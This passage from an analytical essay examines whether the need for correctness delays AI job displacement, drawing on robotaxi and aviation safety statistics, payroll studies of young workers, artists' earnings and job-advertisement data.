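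Regulators have accepted automatic landing where the alternative is worse. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved for a small aircraft in 2020, chooses an airport, radios air traffic control in a synthetic voice, lands and stops the engines. It is meant for emergencies in which the pilot can no longer fly. Without it the passengers would probably die, so it is worth having even if it flies less well than a healthy pilot. Its first use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure and the two pilots on board let Autoland complete the landing near Denver.

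Aircraft with nobody at the controls have so far been small. In a November 2023 test, the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft often used for cargo, with no one on board and a remote pilot supervising. The test did not give the company approval to carry freight. China has gone further with passengers. Its regulator certified the EHang EH216-S, a pilotless two-seat electric aircraft, in October 2023, and in March 2025 it gave two companies permission to operate it commercially. Short sightseeing trips at low altitude put only two people at risk at a time, so this approval is a poor guide to when a pilotless airliner might be approved.

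### How many miles does a driverless car need?

Driving has its own version of the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill no more often than people do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For a reliability R per mile and a confidence level C, the distance without a death is

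n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R) = ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need 12.5 years in the best case. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe through test driving before putting them on sale. They were right about test fleets of that size. The driving they considered impossible before sale has since happened, partly as a commercial service. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take 16 months, and 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years rather than 400.

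Waymo's 271 million miles almost equal the 275 million in the calculation, but they are still weak evidence about deaths. At the 2013 rate, human driving would lead to about three deaths over that distance, and about one time in 20 there would be none, just by luck. Waymo's count has to include deaths that other people cause, because the human figure does. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

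Injuries are common enough to compare. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, did so independently in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The table sets its result, with the rates given by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), beside those that Waymo publishes itself:

| Kind of crash | Source and period | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
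|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to the police | IIHS, 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any injury | Waymo, to March 2026 | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | Waymo, to March 2026 | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo, to March 2026 | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

The last row corresponds to three crashes, where Waymo would have expected 50 from human drivers. Chance can shift a count this small, but even if the true figure were nine, the reduction would be 82 percent. Waymo's September 2026 update gives 841 fewer injury crashes, still an 82 percent reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The reduction in serious crashes is now 95 percent, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

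### Is the comparison fair?

People don't report every crash, whereas robotaxi companies have to report even minor ones. Waymo corrects for this by assuming that police never hear of 32 percent of human injury crashes, which raises the human rate. Without the correction, the human rate would be 3.91 × 0.68 = 2.66 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 73 percent lower, instead of 82 percent.

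The IIHS researchers instead removed robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported. They kept 22 percent of the 736 crashes on public roads across all companies. This took judgement. An opened airbag was grounds for keeping a crash, but a complaint of pain from someone who walked away was not. They found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure, which is good evidence that Waymo hasn't simply chosen a flattering method.

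The advantage varies by city. IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent below that of human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35 percent below in San Francisco and 4 percent above in Austin, where the data covered few miles. These results cover only Waymo. Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so outsiders can't work out how often their cars crash.

For the question of displacement, a more serious weakness is that Waymo compares its cars with everybody who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41 percent of fatal crashes. Robotaxis replace professional drivers, and a sober professional also avoids much of this risk. Waymo says that it would like to compare its cars with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, but that the public data on their crashes and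 miles are not good enough. The present figures show that robotaxis are safer than the average driver, but not whether they are much safer than a good cab driver.

The mileage evidence also comes from earlier versions of the software. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini notes, in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), that the statistical argument assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo keeps updating its cars and sending them to new places. Most updates presumably help, but an update can introduce an error into the whole fleet at once, while a human driver's bad habit stays with that driver. In June 2026, a recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Such failures are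 the long tail that investors had in mind when they chose self-driving cars as their example of expensive correctness. They still happen, but the cars remain on the road.

Some critics reject the comparison with human drivers altogether. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes the argument that a drug company can't excuse a death in a trial by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway, so a robotaxi company shouldn't excuse one by pointing to human drivers. He finds both this argument and the statistical case compelling. A company must answer for each person it harms, as the analogy suggests. But regulators approve drugs that sometimes kill, after comparing them with the alternative, so the comparison still has to be part of the decision.

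### What has happened to drivers?

Robotaxis do a large amount of work that people would otherwise be paid to do. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, or about 51,000 a day. NetChoice, a lobby group for technology companies, puts the national figure at more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 cities, ten times as many as two years earlier.

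If, for illustration, a full-time driver gives 20 rides a day, the California rides equal the daily work of about 2,550 drivers. The real loss of work is probably smaller. Some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or driven themselves, and others take a Waymo because they like riding alone.

Ride counts don't measure drivers' pay. When Uber entered a city, taxi drivers' hourly earnings fell while the number of jobs held up, and robotaxis could have the same effect on Uber's drivers, since a driver who waits longer between passengers still counts as employed. A good test would be a difference-in-differences study comparing drivers' hourly earnings in San Francisco and Phoenix with those in similar cities that robotaxis have not reached. It is fair to say that robotaxis have taken over paid driving in a few cities, but it is too early to say how much poorer drivers are until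 someone has done such a study well.

Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Human drivers also cover miles without passengers, but they bear much of that cost themselves. A company that owns its cars pays for every empty mile, which may slow its expansion into places where customers are far apart.

### Why cars went first

A self-driving car in trouble can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it has found a runway and landed. On the same day in December 2025 that Autoland landed the King Air, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars halted in the street and blocked traffic. This was a failure, and it could have delayed an ambulance, but stopping usually turns a dangerous problem into an annoying one. In terms of the four meanings of correctness, the car has a way to abandon a bad output before it does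 much harm, which the aircraft mostly lacks.

Evidence about safety also accumulates faster for cars, partly because they have so many minor accidents. Americans reported 77 road injuries and about one death for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company can show that it matches the human injury rate after about 4 million miles without an injury, which Waymo drives in a week. Airliners hurt people so rarely that their designers have to learn from near misses and component failures instead.

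Human drivers set a lower safety benchmark than the aviation standard, but the gap is smaller than the standard's one-in-a-billion figure suggests. Driving 275 million miles at 25 miles an hour takes 11 million hours, compared with the 3 billion hours needed to demonstrate the aviation standard. But the one-in-a-billion limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. The target for all of an aircraft's systems together is one accident in 10 million hours, while American drivers have about one death in 3.7 million hours at that speed. The aviation target is therefore about three times as strict as the human benchmark, not 270 times as the limit for a single failure would imply. Aircraft are so much harder to certify because the manufacturer must demonstrate safety for each kind of failure before the aircraft carries paying passengers, whereas a robotaxi company can start with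 a few cars in easy suburbs and expand as its safety record grows.

Removing pilots would also save less money per passenger than removing taxi drivers. If two pilots cost $1,000 on a flight with 180 passengers, removing them saves each passenger $5.56. In a taxi, one or two passengers cover the driver's wage. Even if the safety rules were the same, investors would probably have funded self-driving taxis first.

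None of these reasons settles how much of the delay comes from technology and how much from law, liability and trust. The law requires two pilots, so an airline couldn't fly with one even if its software were good enough. But repealing that rule would not supply the missing evidence of safety. Large aircraft currently face both a legal and a technical barrier, and EASA's research gives no reason to think that the law is holding back a finished product.

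In October 2023 a self-driving car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the crash, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis a year later. The accident and the way Cruise handled it mattered more than any average accident rate. Casado and Wang had noticed that people often expect AI to do better than a human, and a company that depends on permits has to meet that expectation.

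Concerns about liability can lead companies to put a person back behind the wheel even when the software developer thinks nobody is needed. In spring 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in trucks with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, asked Aurora to put someone in that seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but maintained that its system could drive safely without one.

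## Which occupations have lost jobs first, and is correctness the reason?

Freelance sites and robotaxis account for a small part of the labour market. Most programmers and nearly all airline pilots work for an employer, and payroll records show how many people employers keep and hire. The most detailed American records come from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026.

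Researchers divided occupations into five groups by exposure, using published ratings of how much of each occupation's work a text model could do or speed up. Software developers and customer service agents are in the most exposed group, graphic designers and art directors are in the second, and truck drivers, taxi drivers and airline pilots are in the middle group.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent. Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three:

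0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The two results are compatible because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold about 7 percent of the jobs in the sample, and a little over half of those jobs are in exposed occupations, so the shortfall is less than 1 percent of all jobs.

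The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations left their jobs less often than before, and base pay hardly diverged. A graduate who never gets a first programming job isn't counted in layoffs, but this is still displacement if AI is the reason.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates these results every month. In October 2026 it showed that employment had fallen sharply among software developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly among the next-youngest groups and grown among older ones. Customer service agents followed a similar pattern. According to a newsletter by Sivan, the study's 2025 version found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20 percent between October 2022 and July 2025. The study does not chart employment separately for any creative occupation.

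Young developers did not keep their jobs noticeably longer than customer service agents did, even though mistakes in code can do more harm. A wrong answer from customer service usually leads to a refund or an annoyed caller, while faulty code can let an attacker in. This suggests that the need for correctness does not protect a whole occupation.

The need for correctness may protect experienced workers within an occupation rather than the occupation as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is automating the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that used to justify hiring beginners. A senior developer who once gave such tasks to a junior and reviewed the result can now give them to AI, but the review still needs someone with experience.

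### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, call their findings descriptive patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. One reason is that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was already following a different trend. In firms with records back to 2018, young people's employment in these occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, and the other 17, nearly all of which came after ChatGPT's release, took relative employment below its earlier level.

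Allowing for education makes a bigger difference. The most exposed occupations lost 18 points relative to the least exposed, but only 9 once the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. The smaller figure is the better one if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared for work. But if AI is especially good at what universities teach, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

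Accounting for interest rates, which are often blamed for the slump in technology hiring, makes almost no difference to the estimate. Neither does excluding computer occupations, so the pattern isn't limited to programmers. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that with the broadest set of controls, the declines are statistically significant only from 2024, so earlier declines probably had causes other than AI.

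The payroll sample also leans towards large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial firms, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed occupations doing better than their peers. The result is therefore more secure for office work than for the country as a whole.

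Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reviews other research, which reaches mixed conclusions. A Danish study finds the same age pattern, but no difference between firms that encourage workers to use AI and firms that don't. One American study finds that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, while another attributes the drop in junior hiring to remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the remote-work test on payroll data, the link with AI remained.

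The best evidence that AI plays a part comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude as automation, where the user hands over a task, or augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together. Young people's employment fell in occupations with a lot of automation, by about 10 percent for each standard deviation of automation, but showed no such link with augmentation. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that difference.

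Anthropic's definition of automation includes "feedback loops", in which a user runs the AI's code and pastes back the error message until the code works. The error messages are a crude automatic check on correctness. But the definition also includes requests that users hand over with hardly any interaction, such as formatting a document. The employment result therefore fits the argument that easy checking speeds displacement, but it could equally come from tasks that nobody checks closely.

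### Why artists' earnings look stable

The payroll study is limited evidence about artists, because many of them work for themselves. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis compared artistic occupations with high and low exposure from 2017 to 2024, using government wage statistics and the American Community Survey, which includes the self-employed. His exposure scores, based on the same ratings that the payroll study used, are about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers. In effect, he tested whether composers and animators did worse than actors and dancers after ChatGPT's release.

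Earnings did not clearly fall for artists more exposed to generative AI. Makridis's estimates are mostly near zero and sometimes slightly positive. The employment results are mixed. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports weaker growth in 2023 for more exposed artists in some calculations. AI could explain this, but dancers and actors were also regaining work as theatres recovered from the pandemic, which would make more exposed artists, such as composers, look worse by comparison.

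Hours changed more clearly than earnings. Artists in exposed occupations worked more hours from 2022 to 2024. Makridis, writing for the Association for Cultural Economics International, says this may reflect more rounds of revision and experiment without higher pay. If someone works 5 percent more hours for 1 percent more money, their hourly pay falls by about 4 percent, and lower pay is one form of displacement. But ChatGPT can't have started the rise in hours, because the rise began in 2022 and ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that year.

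Earnings stayed stable even though freelance designers and writers had clearly lost work by 2023, partly because official occupational categories are broad. American statistics group illustrators with painters and sculptors. If illustrators were a quarter of that category and their income fell by 20 percent while painters' and sculptors' income stayed the same, the category's average would fall by only 5 percent.

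The exposure scores cause a different problem because they describe what text models can do. The main threat to illustrators comes from image generators, so an occupation that consists mainly of drawing can get a modest score while it is losing commissions. Its losses then count as losses among less exposed artists, which makes the estimated effect of AI smaller.

The sums on freelance sites were also small. The designers and writers whom Hui and colleagues followed lost only about $10 a month on average, which would hardly show up in a survey of annual earnings. An illustrator who loses most of her commissions and takes a job in a shop may also no longer count as an artist, in which case she drops out of the average for artists' earnings instead of lowering it.

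Finally, the data stop in 2024. In an interview for W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), Makridis stresses that his research covers the early days of generative AI and that the statistical uncertainty was high. His work is good evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay by 2024, but it is weak evidence about illustrators and doesn't cover the much better tools of 2026.

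Longer-term pay figures look worse but don't point to AI either. A second Adobe report, based on official pay data, finds that fine artists lost 12.1 percent of their purchasing power over the decade to 2025, and film and video editors lost 10.1 percent. Most of that decade had passed before AI-generated images were on sale.

### Industries and job advertisements

Government payroll data for whole industries give a less reassuring picture than artists' earnings do. Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026), in *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*, studied film and music, publishing, and broadcasting. Average employment there fell by 6.0 percent between the last quarters of 2022 and 2024, while it rose by 3.9 percent in other industries. Since

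0.940 / 1.039 ≈ 0.905,

these industries ended up 9.5 percent below where they would have been had they kept pace. The two groups had moved in parallel before.

These figures, however, are for industries rather than occupations. Film studios employ accountants, and "publishing" includes software companies, so some of the lost jobs may have been programming jobs. Strikes also stopped much of Hollywood's work for months in 2023. Palmedo and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline, and their data leave out the self-employed, who were the first to lose commissions.

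Job advertisements are more recent and name the occupation, but companies that sell data or software published several of the sources, including Bloomberry's *What impact is AI having on the job market?*, LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* and the Adobe study of creative work. The Indeed Hiring Lab is the research arm of a large job site.

| US job advertisements | Change | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
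| Computer graphic artists | −33% | 2025 | Bloomberry |
| Writers | −28% | 2025 | Bloomberry |
| Photographers | −28% | 2025 | Bloomberry |
| All jobs | −8% | 2025 | Bloomberry |
| Creative professionals | +8% | September 2025 to April 2026 | Adobe |
| Customer service | about −30% | From a peak in early 2022 | LinkUp |
| Software development | −27.5% | February 2020 to June 2026 | Indeed Hiring Lab |
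| Software development | +14% | Year to April 2026 | Indeed Hiring Lab |

The two figures for creative work conflict less than they seem to. Adobe counted job advertisements from Indeed and two design sites in September 2025, but had to switch to a different supplier for April 2026 after Indeed changed its policy, so the 8 percent rise may reflect the new source. Bloomberry also found that creative leadership roles were holding up while jobs carrying out the work declined, so a total for all creative professionals could hide a loss for illustrators.

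Job advertisements for programmers don't follow the progress of AI. According to ADP Research, the United States already employed fewer software developers in January 2024, when AI coding tools were still weak, than it had six years earlier. Advertisements then recovered during 2025 and 2026, as the tools became good enough to rewrite whole programs. If AI's ability were the main influence on hiring, one would expect hiring to fall as the tools improved.

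The recovery may not help the people who lost out earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 47 percent of software job advertisements now mention AI. LinkUp's count of entry-level job advertisements in all fields has fallen by roughly 70 percent from its 2022 peak.

Liu and Webber (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, find no drop in firms' total job advertisements where AI adoption is higher. They point out that these totals could still hide losses in particular occupations. If a firm advertises for one more AI engineer and one fewer graphic artist, its total stays the same.

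### Why automated tasks need not mean lost jobs

When AI makes software cheaper to write, customers may order more of it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that its exposure measures leave out this extra demand, and a simple calculation shows how much it can matter.

Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by a share s, and the price falls in the same proportion. Labour per unit and the price are then both 1 − s times their old level. The elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly customers respond to price. If it is constant, they buy (1 − s)^(−e) times as much as before. Employment is the amount sold times the labour in each unit, so it becomes

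(1 − s)^(−e) × (1 − s) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

of its former level. If AI halves the labour, s is 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls to 0.5^0.5, or 71 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, it rises to 0.5^(−0.5), or 141 percent. At exactly 1, it stays the same.

Two occupations with equal exposure and equally strict standards can fare very differently, with one losing nearly a third of its jobs while the other grows by two fifths, if lower prices increase demand for one more than the other. A town needs a limited number of tax returns even if they get cheaper, but a company that gets its first program for half the price may want three more.

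The assumption about price is generous, because labour is seldom the only cost. If pay makes up half the price, halving the labour cuts the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment is then

0.5 × 0.75^(−1.5) ≈ 0.77

of its former level, so an occupation that would have grown shrinks by 23 percent. If the firm keeps the whole saving as profit, customers buy no more than before and employment halves.

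The formula also assumes that every additional unit still needs a person. On the stock-image site, demand grew a lot after AI pictures arrived, but those pictures met all of the growth. By contrast, the Bun and GitHub rewrites were extra projects that still needed engineers.

Whether AI can do the whole job may explain some of the difference between illustrators and programmers better than correctness does. A client can use AI to get a finished picture without an illustrator, whereas a software project has usually still needed a programmer for some part of it. Programmers keep that advantage only as long as AI can't do the whole project.

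### When did losses first appear?

The dates below combine the payroll results with the evidence on freelancers, translators, drivers and pilots.

| Occupation | First sign of lost work | What fell | How well the evidence points to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | Between 2010 and 2023 from older machine translation; 2023 from chatbots | Job growth, then freelance job posts | Fairly well: jobs grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more |
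| Illustrators and designers | 2022–23, after the first image generators | Freelance jobs, earnings and job posts | Fairly well, though the sums were small |
| Writers | The months after November 2022 | Freelance jobs, earnings and job posts | Best of the six: three studies agree |
| Programmers | 2023 on one freelance site; about 2024 in payrolls, for young workers | Job posts, then hiring | Disputed: another freelance study found no overall fall, and technology hiring had already slumped |
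| Drivers | No measured fall in jobs or pay yet | Rides that people would otherwise have driven | Robotaxis clearly do the work, but nobody has measured drivers' losses |
| Airline pilots | None so far | Nothing yet | Conventional automation removed navigators and flight engineers by the 1990s |

The payroll date is approximate, because the result that becomes significant in 2024 covers exposed occupations together, not programmers alone.

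These dates also depend on where researchers looked. Freelance sites record every job post, so economists could detect a change within months. Drivers may already have lost income that nobody has measured.

Translators were the first to lose jobs, even though a translation can be plainly wrong. Pilots are last in the order, as the wider form of the a16z claim predicts. The gap between illustrators and programmers is a few months to two years, which is short for a forecast of "long before".

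### Is it correctness, or something that comes with it?

Illustrators and pilots differ in nearly everything that could affect automation, so the order above can't by itself identify the reason.

| Occupation | Often freelance? | Delivers a file? | Many public examples to train on? | Does the law require a qualified person? | Physical work? | Can an error kill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
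| Writer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| Translator | Yes | Yes | In the larger languages | For some work | No | Rarely |
| Programmer | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Taxi driver | Often | No | No, companies had to record their own | In many places | Yes | Yes |
| Airline pilot | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any of these columns would put pilots last. Separating them requires pairs of workers who differ in one column and little else.

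A client can stop ordering pictures from a freelancer without laying anyone off. New Bearings cites a study by the payments company Ramp, which found that more than half of the businesses that paid for freelance platforms in 2022 had stopped by 2025. The platforms' share of company budgets fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share spent on AI models rose from zero to 2.85 percent. Some of those businesses may have hired the same freelancers directly, so the figures may overstate the lost work.

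Most of the gap between illustrators and programmers disappears when both work freelance, as it did on the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied. This suggests that artists seemed to lose work much earlier partly because more of them freelance. Uber drivers also work job by job, but AI reached them late, so the type of contract can't explain the whole order in which occupations lost work. A cleaner test would compare freelance and staff illustrators at the same publishers, since both draw to the same standard.

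Digital delivery may explain which occupations lost jobs first, because a machine that produces files can replace a person who sends files. Lin's comparison of digital artists with craft makers is consistent with this explanation, but she measured works posted, not sales. Four of the six occupations in the table deliver files, so digital delivery can't explain the order among those four. To separate its effect from that of correctness, researchers could compare musicians who record background music with musicians who play at weddings, since neither group has a firm standard to meet. If only the musicians who record lose work, the form of delivery matters even when correctness is not a factor.

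**Training data** may also explain which occupations lost jobs first. Developers could collect pictures, text and code from the web, while self-driving car companies had to record millions of miles themselves. But plentiful examples aren't enough, since image generators still couldn't draw comics when Pixiv was full of them. The best comparisons are between translators of Spanish and of Icelandic, or between programmers who use a popular language and those who use a rare one, because the standard of correctness is the same and only the number of examples differs. This explanation may already be getting weaker, since Claude translated half a million lines of Zig, a programming language few people use.

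Advertisements for photographers fell as much as those for writers, even though photography includes physical work that AI can't do. In Adobe's survey, 57.6 percent of American photo professionals made substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting backgrounds, but only 8.1 percent did so when setting up cameras and lights. A shop can now get a picture of a mug on a table without hiring a photographer, but a couple who want pictures of their own wedding still need one. Product and wedding photographers use the same equipment and skills, so comparing them would show whether physical work protects people only when the customer wants a record of a real event.

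The law protects some jobs regardless of what software can do. Airlines, for example, must carry two pilots. Robotaxis show the law's effect most clearly, because the same car could drive in two similar cities, only one of which permits it. If drivers' earnings fall only where robotaxis are legal, then the law determines when the loss arrives, though legislators may have banned the cars because they think them dangerous. Comparing certified and ordinary translators is less useful. The law requires certified translators where mistakes can do serious harm, so a difference in job losses could come from either the rule or the harm it is meant to prevent.

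Testing whether correctness matters requires comparing similar jobs that differ in how much harm an error can do. Delivery dispatchers and ambulance dispatchers both take calls, work at a screen and draw a salary, but only ambulance dispatchers can cause a caller's death by sending a vehicle to the wrong street. The payroll study places both in a single category among the most exposed occupations. Splitting that category would show whether the potential for harm delays displacement, although most ambulance dispatchers work for public bodies, which may be slower to change for other reasons.

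That pair tests only the effect of how much harm an error does. a16z and Karpathy disagree about how checking affects displacement, and programmers offer the best way to study that. Some teams maintain code with a thorough test suite and others maintain code with almost no tests, often at the same company, in the same language and for the same pay. If the need to check protects programmers, both kinds of team should keep hiring juniors as long as their code has to be right. If automatic checkers speed displacement, the teams with good tests should stop hiring them first.
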